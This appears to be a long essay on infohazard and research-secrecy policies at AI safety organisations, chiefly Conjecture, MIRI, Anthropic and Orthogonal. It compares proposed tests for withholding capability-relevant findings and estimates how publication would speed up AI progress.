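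Conjecture promised to be lenient about mistakes, especially in the first few months, and encouraged staff to report them as quickly as possible so that it could improve the rules. Unless a leak was especially egregious, nobody would be fired for raising a concern in good faith. This leniency has a practical benefit, since a company may learn of an accidental leak only if the person responsible reports it. Someone who expected to be fired would have good reason to stay silent, and the company couldn't then limit the damage.

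The policy is less clear about someone who shares information deliberately without meaning to break the rule, such as an engineer who tells a friend about a result he sincerely believes isn't covered. It refers both to "intentional violation" and to whether "the sharing" was intentional, and those two tests give opposite answers in his case. He could have avoided the problem by asking the project leader first, as the policy told staff to do when in doubt.

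The policy also covered outside collaborators, but its clause on nondisclosure agreements mentioned only employees and interns. Conjecture couldn't fire collaborators, though it could stop working with them. Beyond that, it relied on their fear of ruining their reputations in a small field.

### Living with a secret

The last part of the advice covered the emotional toll of secrecy. Conjecture described its staff as generally young and mostly immigrants, who socialised mainly with colleagues and spent much of that time talking about projects and ideas. Employees on secret projects therefore lost much of what they could talk about with the people they saw most.

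Conjecture thought that the difficulty of keeping secrets "should be embraced", that trying to ease it might make things worse, and that by default it should avoid employing people who struggled with it. But it admitted that it couldn't select people that carefully. Most people don't know how they will cope with a secret until they have one, so asking them at an interview wouldn't help.

Conjecture treated strain as a security problem as well as a welfare problem, because a stressed or isolated person is more likely to talk. It thought the risk was higher when someone's main project was secret, when the secrecy lasted a long time, when the project was frightening, and when trusted friends were outside the silo. It also mentioned personality and life circumstances. A long and frightening project puts everyone in its silo under pressure at the same time, which is another reason to doubt the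 independence assumption.

The company considered several remedies but promised none of them. It could make sure that nobody had only secret work, put colleagues who were used to being open with each other in the same silo, or add a trusted person to a silo for emotional support, who would know the general outline but not the technical details. Two staff members volunteered as confidants for anyone who preferred not to approach the founders.

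In the leak calculation, a support person adds risk because one more person knows the secret, but a small improvement in the other members' reliability can offset this. If the newcomer is 95% reliable and their presence raises the reliability of each of the five members from 95% to 96%, the secret is very slightly safer than before. A support person who knows only the outline also has less to give away.

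Conjecture also wanted secrecy to carry no social penalty and no prestige. It wrote that access to a secret was "by no means a sign of social status", and that a junior engineer might know things that a senior one did not. This is harder to achieve than keeping a list of who knows a secret. In *Secrets at work*, Slepian, Anicich and Halevy (2024) used surveys and experiments with 12,211 participants in total to study people who keep secrets for their employers. Keeping such secrets made people feel more isolated, which added to their stress at work. It also made them feel that they had higher status, and they found their work more meaningful. The isolation and stress support Conjecture's worries about strain. The feeling of higher status suggests that employees will tend to feel important when a company trusts them with a secret, even if company policy discourages it.

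Conjecture let employees tell others that they worked on secret projects, provided that they added nothing more. Saying that much is enough to gain status from a secret, because other people can't admire someone for having one unless they know it exists. In *This article explains the secrecy paradox, but don't tell anyone!*, Bergman (2026) studied a Swedish web forum where users had spent more than 16 years discussing a supposed government bunker from the Cold War. Some users claimed to know where it was but refused to tell, and such hints helped to sustain a steep hierarchy in the discussion. The comparison is loose, because these users were anonymous hobbyists rather than a company's staff, and some of them may have known nothing.

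## How can anyone tell whether a finding is dangerous enough to keep secret?

In November 2022 Roman Leventov, a reader on LessWrong, complained that Conjecture had published "more of a process document" than a policy. He wanted rules to help a researcher decide whether to treat a particular idea as an infohazard, and why, but found none apart from the five presumptive infohazards. He guessed that Conjecture either left the question to project leaders and the coordinator or had written criteria but not published them.

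The complaint was fair, because a procedure for recording who knows a secret doesn't help someone decide whether a finding should be kept secret. Several people have since proposed tests for this. They disagree mostly about what to do when evidence is missing, as it usually is with a new idea.

### Conceivable harm or strong evidence

Under Conjecture's test, any new project that could conceivably lead to capabilities progress should start as secret. Conjecture thought that some leaks do little damage and others do a great deal, and that people usually can't tell which beforehand. If so, restricting everything at first makes sense. But any better understanding of a language model could conceivably help someone improve it, so the test, taken literally, would cover most interpretability research.

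Beren Millidge, who had worked at Conjecture, proposed nearly the opposite in August 2023. He thought people should call an idea infohazardous only if they had strong evidence of four things:

1. It advances capabilities by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.
2. It works in practice on real systems at scale.
3. The machine-learning community doesn't already know about it.
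4. It is useful only for capabilities and has no implications for safety.

Part of his argument was that most clever ideas in machine learning fail when properly tested. Researchers rarely publish failures, so an apparent gap in the literature may be an idea that several PhD students tried and abandoned. He also thought that secrecy prevents people from finding out that their ideas are wrong. But he wrote that someone who discovered a completely new way to train networks 100 times faster should generally not share it.

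The record of interpretability research gives some support to his view of the odds. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* discusses H3, a language-model design that drew on interpretability work. One commenter on the post knew of other capability papers that credited such work, but of none that had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. The commenter warned against relying on this, because so few capability advances last that each case is weak evidence, and one that did last could have a very large effect.

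Millidge's second condition is hard for a small organisation to check. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little or nothing in small models and become more valuable as computation grows. In his made-up example, a new design makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. A safety group that could afford only the small run would see a 10% gain and might think the design harmless. To get strong evidence of danger, it would have to scale the method up and make it work, which is capabilities research. So the condition would often allow a small group to publish simply because it couldn't afford the test.

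The fourth condition is also too strict. Since all four must hold, a method that made training ten times faster and helped slightly with interpretability would not count as an infohazard. Millidge's remark about the hundredfold speed-up suggests that he didn't want this result. A better condition would weigh the safety benefit against the harm instead of requiring no benefit at all.

### Who says it, and to whom

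Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who had also commented on Conjecture's policy, made three objections to Millidge's conditions. He first asked what exactly a person is deciding to say, to whom and in what setting. If transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, requires a fundamentally new method, somebody has probably already proposed it and been ignored. Few people will listen if an unknown person proposes it again, but more will listen if a leader in the field presents it in a keynote talk or if someone releases code that anyone can run.

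On this view, a finding can be safe to share in one form but dangerous in another. A researcher might describe a method in a short forum post without releasing the polished code, or explain it to three colleagues but not at a conference. Conjecture relied on similar reasoning when it told staff not to reveal their interest in published techniques.

Byrnes also rejected proof at scale as a general requirement. He compared current AI systems to aeroplanes and transformative AI to a rocket that nobody has built yet. Early rockets would be far worse than aeroplanes, and for a long time wouldn't fly at all, because they need parts, such as rocket fuel, that nobody has invented. Inventing the fuel would be real progress even though it wouldn't make any aeroplane faster. He thought obscure theoretical neuroscientists were doing the most infohazardous AI work because, although their models do nothing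 impressive, a full understanding of the brain would be a recipe for building transformative AI.

How much this matters depends on whether a fundamentally new method is needed. If larger versions of present systems are enough, testing an idea on present systems is a reasonable way to find out whether it is dangerous. Byrnes attributed part of the disagreement to experience, since Millidge worked closer to mainstream capabilities research.

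His last objection was to the condition about safety. He would ask whether capabilities researchers are likely to find the idea and publish it anyway before transformative AI arrives. If they are, it may make sense to keep quiet and work on something else until they do, even if the idea has some use for safety. Little is lost by waiting if there is other important work to do or if the idea turns out to be wrong.

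### Publishing almost nothing

Leake (2024) would withhold far more, arguing in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* that safety researchers should share nearly all such work only in private, with colleagues they trust. Many more people are trying to build superintelligence than to align it, they have more money, and alignment needs more work that has to be done in sequence. The outcome depends on which group succeeds first. In Leake's view, a finding that helps both groups therefore usually does harm, because it helps the larger group more.

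Leake also rejected two common reasons for publishing. A finding's small size doesn't justify publishing it if it helps capabilities more than alignment, because the overall risk depends on many small contributions. Publishing an idea that is "already out there" can still draw more attention to it, which Leake said people should avoid. Leake advised researchers with nobody to confide in to keep their ideas to themselves, but made an exception for writing that helps people reason better or shows capabilities researchers the danger of their work.

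This argument depends on how much an idea would help a large company compared with the safety field, which Leake didn't measure. A large company already has more ideas than it can test, so one more may add little to its progress. The same idea could be worth much more to the smaller safety field. The argument is more convincing for a cheaper training method than for a way of detecting deception.

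A researcher may also hear about an idea that a colleague considers dangerous but she considers trivial. In *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models*, Thane Ruthenis proposed that she keep it to herself anyway. Researchers have very different ideas about where the danger lies, and the correct view probably looks wrong to most of them. If everyone felt free to repeat whatever seemed harmless to them, either the dangerous ideas would get out or people would stop talking to anyone who disagreed with them.

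Ruthenis pointed out that, taken alone, the rule would let any stranger stop a researcher from discussing birds by telling her the topic is dangerous. He therefore added an exception that lets her speak freely about an idea she already knew or later discovers herself, since her knowledge then doesn't come only from other alignment researchers. Under this exception, telling her a secret doesn't make her more likely to spread it. Ruthenis admitted that she might half-consciously use what she was told to rediscover the idea and believe she had done so independently.

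One commenter on the post asked why, if Alice describes her own research and Bob thinks it dangerous, the listener should obey Bob, who has nothing to do with it. Under a narrower rule, listeners would respect only the wishes of the person who told them. Alice could still safely confide in someone, but the rule wouldn't protect against the possibility that Bob is right and everyone else is wrong. Treating Bob's worry as evidence, without giving him a veto, seems a sensible compromise.

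### A rough estimate

None of these rules measures how much harm a publication would do. A simple estimate multiplies three numbers: the chance that the finding works, how much it would speed up AI progress, and the counterfactual lead time (how much later others would have found the result if nobody had published it).

With made-up numbers, suppose a finding has a 30% chance of working, would make AI progress 5% faster, and would take others another six months to discover. The expected harm is

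0.30 × 0.05 × 6 months = 0.09 months,

or about three days of progress brought forward.

Suppose first that the finding is certain to work. If the researcher publishes it, developers start moving 5% faster that day instead of six months later. After those six months, their pace is the same either way, so the lasting difference is the head start they gained, which is 5% of six months, or about nine days. Because the finding has only a 30% chance of working, the expected head start is about three days.

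The 5% must refer to AI progress as a whole. A method that cuts the cost of training by 5% is a one-off saving and usually matters much less. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and estimated that shared improvements in method cut the computation needed for a given test score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. If that took about 20 months, a 5% saving is worth roughly two weeks of shared progress. Once others make the same saving, the first developers lose their head start and keep only what they achieved with the spare computing power in the meantime.

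Even as a speed-up of AI progress, 5% is high for an ordinary finding. If researchers published 100 such findings and 30 of them worked, AI progress would be more than four times as fast (1.05³⁰ ≈ 4.3). Machine-learning conferences publish far more than 100 papers without speeding up progress that much.

Rare discoveries matter much more than ordinary ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that one change accounted for 72% of the efficiency gains in language models, measured on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of computation. That change was the move from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, which current language models use. Most of the rest came from better balancing model size and the amount of training text.

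Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the finding in the example would double the pace of progress and that nobody else would find it for three years. That adds 0.01 × 1 × 36 months, or about eleven days, which is nearly four times the original estimate. The answer then depends mainly on a small probability that the researcher can hardly judge.

Her other guesses are uncertain too, and the errors multiply. If each of the three numbers could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could lie anywhere between about two and a half hours and two and a half months, so nobody should treat "three days" as a measurement. The formula is still useful for comparing findings, and using it forces people who disagree to say which number they dispute.

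The estimate also omits the benefit to safety research. Suppose publication would speed up safety work as well, and other safety researchers would otherwise wait the same six months for the result. The lead time then multiplies both the benefit and the harm, so it affects how much is at stake but not which is larger. A short lead time therefore can't settle whether to publish, because it supports both the argument that there is no harm in publishing what others will soon find and Byrnes's argument that there is little harm in waiting for them.

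### One finding under six tests

The Baichuan team's change to the attention mechanism, which adds four numbers per attention head, is a good test case. Suppose a safety researcher studying induction heads had found it six months before the team published it, and had tried it only on a small model. She uses the made-up numbers above.

| Test | What she should do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | Make it secret | It could conceivably speed up training |
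| Millidge | Treat it as publishable | She has no evidence that it works at scale |
| Byrnes | Probably wait | Others are likely to publish it, and she has other work |
| Leake | Tell only trusted researchers, if anyone | It probably helps capabilities more than alignment |
| Ruthenis | Decide for herself | She discovered it independently |
| Rough estimate | Compare the harm with the safety benefit | Publishing brings progress forward by about three days |

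When there isn't enough evidence to tell whether a finding is dangerous, a researcher would withhold it under Conjecture's rule, which requires her to show that it is harmless before she releases it, but would release it under Millidge's, which requires her to show that it is dangerous before she withholds it.

Suppose she then obtains the Baichuan team's results from much larger models. Conjecture's rule and Leake's lead to the same answers as before. Millidge's second condition now looks satisfied, but she would still have to show that the gain was larger than a typical conference paper's, and that a finding about how induction heads form had no implications for safety. If the new evidence raises her estimate of the chance that the method works from 30% to 80%, the expected harm rises from about three days to about a week.

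If a researcher tells a colleague about a method and explains that she considers it dangerous, Ruthenis's rule requires him to keep it secret. She may still publish it whenever she likes, and he may too if he later finds it in his own experiments.

The six-month lead time in this example is an assumption. In practice, she would have to guess it, and by 2026 a guess based on the pace of earlier years would probably have been too long.

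### How soon would someone else find it?

Large AI developers now use AI to help with their own research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

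OpenAI has reported a similar change in how its researchers work. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) relays the company's figures for mid-August 2026, when its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every human workday. Researchers who ran experiments were each running more than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. A company that runs more experiments is more likely to find the same trick as a small safety group.

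METR tentatively attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive also has reason to give them more computing power for experiments. This dispute matters for forecasts of AI progress but hardly for lead time, which shortens if a rival finds the method sooner, whether it used better AI or more chips.

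If developers also find new methods twice as fast, the six months in the example become three, and publishing brings progress forward by about a day and a half. At 1.4 times as fast, which may be the better figure because any developer could make the discovery, the six months become a little over four, and publishing brings progress forward by about two days. Both estimates are extrapolations, because METR measured how quickly models improve, not how long companies take to rediscover a particular idea.

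When the field moves faster, each day of lead time also represents more technical progress. If the pace doubles and the lead time halves, publication therefore brings forward as much progress as before. A government that needs a fixed number of months to pass a law loses half as many days, so the harm is halved. But the harm is unchanged for safety researchers who must keep up with each new generation of models, unless their own work has also sped up.

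Lead times have probably shortened most for simple ideas. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (April 2026), Zhao, Luo and colleagues used unlearning to suppress language models' memory of well-known algorithms, then had the models try to reinvent them. The models failed on nearly half, and the algorithms they recovered tended to have a simple structure or core idea. Later models may well do better. An automated search could plausibly find a change like adding four numbers per attention head. A new design as important as the transformer may still have a long lead time, and keeping such a design secret could prevent the most harm.

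Lead time also differs between developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it had removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A leading company may therefore have used a method for a year before a rival discovers it. Mertens and colleagues found that proprietary techniques matter, especially in smaller models, where some developers needed up to 61 times less computation than others for the same performance. At the frontier, computing power explained 80–90% of performance. A published training trick would probably help a company that is behind the most.

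Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October 2026 that the best model anyone could download scored about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. This gives a rough idea of how long catching up takes, and it is close to the six months in the example. But it measures whole models, and a company can catch up by using different methods or more computing power.

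A small safety group can see very little of this from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. The unreleased models made the acceleration clear. Millidge's third condition has the same problem, because three companies can be using a method every day that no published paper mentions.

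Any guess about lead time will soon be out of date, so an organisation could give it an expiry date. One commenter on Ruthenis's post suggested a similar limit for individuals. If she would have found an idea herself a week later, she argued, the person who told her can ask for only a week of silence. An organisation that expects others to find a method within three months could withhold it for three months and then decide again. Conjecture reviewed its access documents once a quarter, so a method with a three-month lead time might be public before its first review.

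## What have other AI safety organisations written down?

An organisation needs a rule for handling a finding while it is still unsure how dangerous the finding is or how soon others will make it. Besides Conjecture, three organisations have said publicly how they handle their own findings: MIRI in 2018, and Anthropic and the small European nonprofit Orthogonal in 2023. All three gave much less detail than Conjecture, and they differ considerably in what they restrict and why.

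### MIRI's rule of November 2018

In November 2018, MIRI announced a nondisclosed-by-default policy, under which it would usually release a result only if it expected the release to have a specific safety benefit. Nate Soares, then its executive director, signed the announcement, which did not specify who would decide or set out a procedure. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* presented MIRI as the first prominent research organisation to take this step. Most AI researchers instead put their papers online before journal review.

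The research that MIRI most wanted to protect had begun in 2017. Engineers normally train AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers a little at a time to reduce its errors. The resulting system works but is hard to understand. MIRI was looking for a different foundation that people could understand and direct from the start. It disclosed few technical details other than that it wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic.

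MIRI called the aim of this work "deconfusion", by which it meant making people able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. It couldn't predict whether deconfusion about alignment would also help people build more powerful AI, and it used two pieces of mathematics to explain why.

The first was interval arithmetic, which gives a lower and an upper bound for each answer instead of one rounded number. For the square root of 2, it might give 1.414 and 1.415. This makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so whoever discovered it could safely tell everyone. The second was probability theory, which researchers relied on heavily when they developed networks that can recognise a cat in a photograph, though it can't do this by itself. MIRI should spread its insights as widely as possible if they resembled interval arithmetic, but if they resembled probability theory,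 spreading them might do harm, and it could take five or ten years to find out. MIRI therefore thought it might have to delay some releases for a very long time.

Conjecture's five examples instead concern faster training, which an engineer might achieve within days or months of a leak. This worry matters most if AGI is close. MIRI acknowledged that its own worry matters less in that case, because there would be little time for anyone to turn a deep theoretical insight into a more capable system. It adopted the rule anyway because its staff disagreed about how long AGI would take, and Soares didn't want to commit to a course that was safe only if AGI was close. By autumn 2023 the median forecast among MIRI's researchers was nine years. By MIRI's argument, anyone who now expects AGI much sooner than that has less reason to keep this kind of theory secret.

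### Secrecy as a way to think

Several of MIRI's reasons had to do with how researchers work. Checking whether an idea about alignment was dangerous took a lot of effort, so MIRI's staff tended to avoid ideas that might be dangerous, sometimes without noticing. Soares had caught himself doing this, and he thought the avoided ideas might include most of the deep insights MIRI was looking for.

MIRI had tried closed retreats and separate rooms where everyone understood that nothing would get out without a long and irritating process. Researchers reported that they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely there. These were impressions, and MIRI gave no comparison of the results. But the mechanism is plausible, and it let researchers discuss an idea with colleagues and put off asking whether it was dangerous until someone wanted to tell outsiders.

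MIRI's experience with logical induction shows why this appealed to its staff. Logical induction is a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The work involved no practical engineering, but MIRI reportedly spent almost six months deciding whether it was safe to release. Under the 2018 rule, MIRI would need to assess the safety of releasing only those results it wanted to publish.

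MIRI also thought that people developing a new subject do better when they aren't imagining how their work will look to others. Early scientific work has often come from solitary or isolated people, and startup founders say that working in secret helps them focus. MIRI did not consider this a major reason by itself.

MIRI gave more weight to the time it takes to explain research. The physicist Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. MIRI compared its current work to Faraday's notes. Engineers weren't using logical induction, and Soares kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood their purpose. He preferred to wait until MIRI had something like Maxwell's equations to share.

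These last arguments would justify some silence even if the research were safe, which makes MIRI's rule broader than an infohazard policy. A harmless result can stay inside because nobody wants to spend a month writing it up. Soares gave an example in the announcement. He had solved the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which asks how a reasoning system could justify trusting a successor at least as powerful as itself. He wrote that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually", since he wasn't putting much time into papers. He evidently didn't think the result was too dangerous to publish. But someone outside MIRI who sees no paper can't tell whether the result is dangerous or just hasn't been written up.

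MIRI expected the rule to make it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get useful criticism, work with outsiders on the same problems and raise money. It planned to offset some of the damage to recruitment, but thought it would probably face most of the other difficulties in full. Even so, it expected the rule to speed up its research significantly overall.

### How MIRI applied the rule

MIRI allowed exceptions for whole research agendas. Evan Hubinger, who joined within about a year of the announcement, explained in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that his work would remain public by default. He and MIRI had agreed that his agenda was a reasonable exception because he thought it important to collaborate with other safety researchers and the wider machine-learning community. He would still review his results for possible harm and try to publish anything he didn't think posed a meaningful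 risk.

A commenter under Hubinger's post read the rule loosely, as allowing research to be published without much bureaucracy if everyone involved thought it should obviously be public. On this reading, the rule was meant to free researchers from pressure to publish too early, not to overrule their considered judgement. The commenter also warned that people used to publishing everything will tend to find their own work "obviously safe" when the evidence doesn't support it.

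On this reading, MIRI's rule is much looser than Conjecture's, although "nondisclosed by default" sounds stricter. The agreement of every project member might be enough for release at MIRI, while at Conjecture it was only one of several conditions. As the commenter pointed out, the weakness is that the people who judge whether a result is safe would also get credit for publishing it.

The rule could be quite restrictive for staff without an exception. In *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris warned that he couldn't answer many questions about his technical work because it wasn't public. He told people to ask anyway, since this was his problem.

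Secrecy between colleagues seems to have begun before the announcement. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, a researcher who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 recalls that staff were told in 2017 not even to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to describe their projects to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

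This is one person's recollection, and it fits badly with the later argument that researchers should be able to share ideas freely inside MIRI. But the arrangement addressed the problem of how two people unknowingly working on the same thing can find each other, which Conjecture's published rules left open.

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Kwa, 2023) gives the clearest description of the rules in daily use. It covers a later project, in which a team of three, which grew to six, worked under Soares's loose supervision from September 2022. The project had a single "info bubble". The researchers needed Soares's approval to take ideas he had shared with them outside the bubble, but they could share their own ideas at their discretion.

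The two categories were hard to separate. The team's purpose was to absorb Soares's way of thinking, so nearly all its members' ideas owed something to him. For example, if Soares described an unusual way of looking at goals and a researcher later used it to find a flaw in a published proposal, explaining her discovery might reveal his idea. Kwa recalled that they would have needed a long conversation about which insights came from which before sharing anything, and that this put them off sharing at all.

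Kwa thought the team had been too cautious, while his colleague Jeremy Gillen found the requirements basically reasonable. Kwa would have preferred to work openly until the research began to produce impressive results, and then go private. Under Conjecture's policy, by contrast, a doubtful project starts secret and may become public later. Kwa's approach would work if danger builds up gradually, which he expected because he thought a sudden breakthrough unlikely. But it would fail if an early and apparently harmless concept turned out years later to be the important one, as MIRI had worried in 2018.

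### What became of the secret research

Two years after MIRI announced the rule, Soares wrote in its *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the non-public project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. They also felt they were moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive.

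The failure is only weak evidence against MIRI's prediction of a significant speed-up from secrecy, because nobody knows how fast the work would have gone in public. It doesn't show that secrecy caused the failure. Ambitious research into new foundations usually fails, whether or not anyone publishes it, and Soares did not list secrecy among the possible causes.

The same update has some evidence on the value of isolation. During the pandemic, many of MIRI's researchers moved to quieter, rural places and lived and worked together in small groups. They found surprisingly large benefits, including quicker feedback and more changes of direction. The biggest change was to give up on the 2017 programme. Isolation may well have helped them think, as MIRI had argued in 2018, and so helped them see that the secret project wasn't working.

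MIRI did not announce a release of the failed work. Some of its staff left and others tried to rescue the project. Many people there, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory behind it. MIRI continued to support the programme on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. It then concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and made policy and communications its main priorities. It again announced no release.

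This outcome is unsurprising given the wording of the 2018 rule. A release needed an explicit decision, usually based on a specific expected benefit, and few people are eager to argue for publishing something that didn't work. Yet a short account of what MIRI had tried and where it got stuck would have a fairly obvious benefit, because it could save another group from spending three years on the same idea. If the approach really doesn't work, the account would give little help to anyone trying to build more powerful AI. But MIRI wasn't sure it didn't work, and anyone who still believed in the theory would have to consider that an outsider might succeed where MIRI had failed.

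Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios in 2018 that MIRI's decision was useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences of such a step. It has generated rather little, because although MIRI was candid about the failure, outsiders cannot judge which of Soares's three explanations is right without seeing the research. They also cannot learn much from what MIRI did publish in those years, such as Hubinger's overview of 11 proposals for building safe AI. MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole, and most of its other programmes were also nondisclosed by default.

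The expected funding trouble is easier to check, at least in part. MIRI received about $6.4 million in 2020, more than two-thirds of it from Open Philanthropy, and felt secure enough to skip its usual winter fundraiser. Small donors had less information. In the comments under *MIRI’s 2025 fundraiser*, one reader asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over several years, and suggested that withholding most of the work might suit large private donors but was a poor way to raise money from the public.

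A MIRI employee replied that the organisation had indeed adopted closed-by-default research years earlier for fear of speeding up AI, but that its reason for not publishing complete lists was to keep the flexibility to try unusual things without justifying each one. The employee also wrote that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". Going by the dates, this may not be the programme that Soares had written off in 2020, so even a reader who follows MIRI closely can't be sure how many secret projects failed.

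### Anthropic's review procedure

In March 2023, when Anthropic was about two years old, one of its founders, Chris Olah, described how the company decided what to publish. He was replying to a reader's comment on Anthropic's account of its safety plans. The reader had understood that Anthropic generally published everything except capabilities research, and doubted that this was the right place to draw the line.

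The reader gave two examples. Anthropic counted reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, as safety research, although the method also makes models more valuable as products. A Stanford laboratory had just published Hyena, a design meant to rival the transformer while needing much less computation to train, and its designers said interpretability research had inspired them. If safety research can lead to results like these, a company can't judge what is safe to publish by which team produced it.

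Olah agreed that no area of research was "blanket safe to publish". He wrote that Anthropic considered every release case by case, weighing the expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities. It had "a formal infohazard review procedure" for difficult cases. He thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company regarded as safe.

Very little else about the procedure is public. Anthropic hasn't said who carries out the review, what makes a case difficult, whether the reviewers can overrule the researchers, or how often they have stopped a publication. People discussing Anthropic's policies were still citing Olah's comment in May 2024, more than a year after he made it. His reason for saying so little is a good reason to keep the criteria private, because a list of the findings Anthropic considers most dangerous would tell readers where to look.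 But it doesn't explain why the company couldn't say who decides, since Conjecture did so without any obvious harm.

An Anthropic employee later defended similar reticence about a different internal policy, the one for reporting breaches of the company's safety commitments. The employee argued that a formal document matters little compared with whether people follow it, and that publishing one takes time and invites hostile misreading. That is true, but people can't tell when a company breaks a rule they can't see.

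Anthropic has continued to withhold information for the reason Olah gave, for example when it redacted evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Whether those redactions went through the infohazard review isn't public. Anthropic competes with other developers, so it would also have had a commercial reason to make the same redactions.

### Orthogonal and the silence elsewhere

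Conjecture had hoped that other organisations would adopt similar policies, and later remarked that none had publicly committed to one. The closest to an exception is Orthogonal, which Tamsin Leake announced in April 2023 to work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals. In the announcement, *Orthogonal*, Leake promised "significant caution" about findings that might advance capabilities, and called Conjecture's policy "a sensible precedent" for deciding who inside the organisation should know what. Leake described unlisted posts as "a reasonable default" for sharing work with outsiders.

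Leake liked Conjecture's policy but did not adopt it in this statement of intent, which neither names a coordinator nor specifies who would approve a release. Conjecture's remark is therefore correct if it means that nobody else had committed to comparable rules, though at least one organisation had used the policy as a model.

The default for outside sharing also differs from that model. Anyone who has the link can read an unlisted post and pass the link on, and the author may never find out who has seen it. Conjecture told its staff to avoid this. An unlisted post keeps a finding away from casual readers and search engines, which gives some protection against drawing attention to an idea, but almost none against a reader who thinks the idea is harmless and forwards it to a friend at an AI company.

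Orthogonal was open about its general direction. Leake named its main research agenda, QACI, in the announcement and encouraged people who wanted to work there to study it first. A new nonprofit that needs staff and money can hardly keep its direction secret. MIRI adopted its rule only once it felt it could manage with less visibility.

In March 2023 a LessWrong user asked which organisations other than Conjecture had infohazard policies. The user believed that Anthropic didn't publish capabilities research, thought MIRI had some kind of default against publishing, and had heard that the Future of Humanity Institute was once developing a policy. That is roughly what an interested outsider could have known at the time, and it's not much better now. No published infohazard policy turned up for any of these eight organisations:

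- Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, which both work on technical alignment
- FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems fail
- Timaeus, which studies how networks develop during training
- EleutherAI
- Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI development
- Goodfire, an interpretability company
- the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing severe suffering in the long-term future

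Some of them may well have internal rules. Anthropic had a formal review procedure that became widely known only because a founder answered a reader's question. A small group may also manage without written rules if its members share an office and talk to each other before publishing anything.

The lack of published rules matters more when researchers from different organisations want to talk. Suppose a Conjecture researcher wants to tell someone at Redwood about a private project. She can check that Redwood is on the list of groups allowed to know, but she can't look up what her listener may tell colleagues, or whether they consider themselves bound by Conjecture's conditions, so she has to settle this in conversation every time. A rule like MIRI's wouldn't help her, because it covers results discovered within MIRI and doesn't address secrets that its staff hear from others.

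### The same result under each rule

The practical differences are easiest to see with a finding that is neither dangerous nor exciting, such as that a promising method for detecting deception in language models doesn't work.

Under Hubinger's exception at MIRI, the researcher would try to publish because the result poses no meaningful risk. Anthropic's test also supports publishing, since even a small benefit outweighs a negligible risk. Under MIRI's general rule, the result would stay internal unless someone thought of a specific benefit and decided to publish it. At Orthogonal, she might write an unlisted post. At Conjecture, she could publish if the project started as public, but if it started as secret she would need the same approvals as for a dangerous finding.

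Failed experiments like this one are common, and they are the results most likely to go unpublished under a rule that requires someone to argue for release. The loss from each is small. Dangerous findings are rare, but publishing one may do far more harm than withholding a hundred failed experiments, which is the best argument for the stricter defaults. An organisation could get most of the benefits of both strict and permissive defaults by letting one person clear harmless negative results quickly, but none of the published rules provides for this.

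They also say little about who decides what to release. Of the four, only Conjecture has named the people who must agree to a release, and it had not settled on its outside reviewers.

| Organisation | What it restricts | Default | Who decides on release | What is known of its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture, 2022 | Findings that could speed up progress towards AGI | Secret, if a new project could conceivably advance capabilities | All project members, the coordinator and a strong majority of outside reviewers | Discussed below |
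| MIRI, 2018 | Most results, whether dangerous or not | Internal, with exceptions for some agendas | Not stated | Its main secret project largely failed, and it announced no release |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Releases whose risk of speeding up AI is too high for their safety benefit | Case by case, with no area exempt | Not stated; difficult cases go to a formal review | No published decisions or reviewers |
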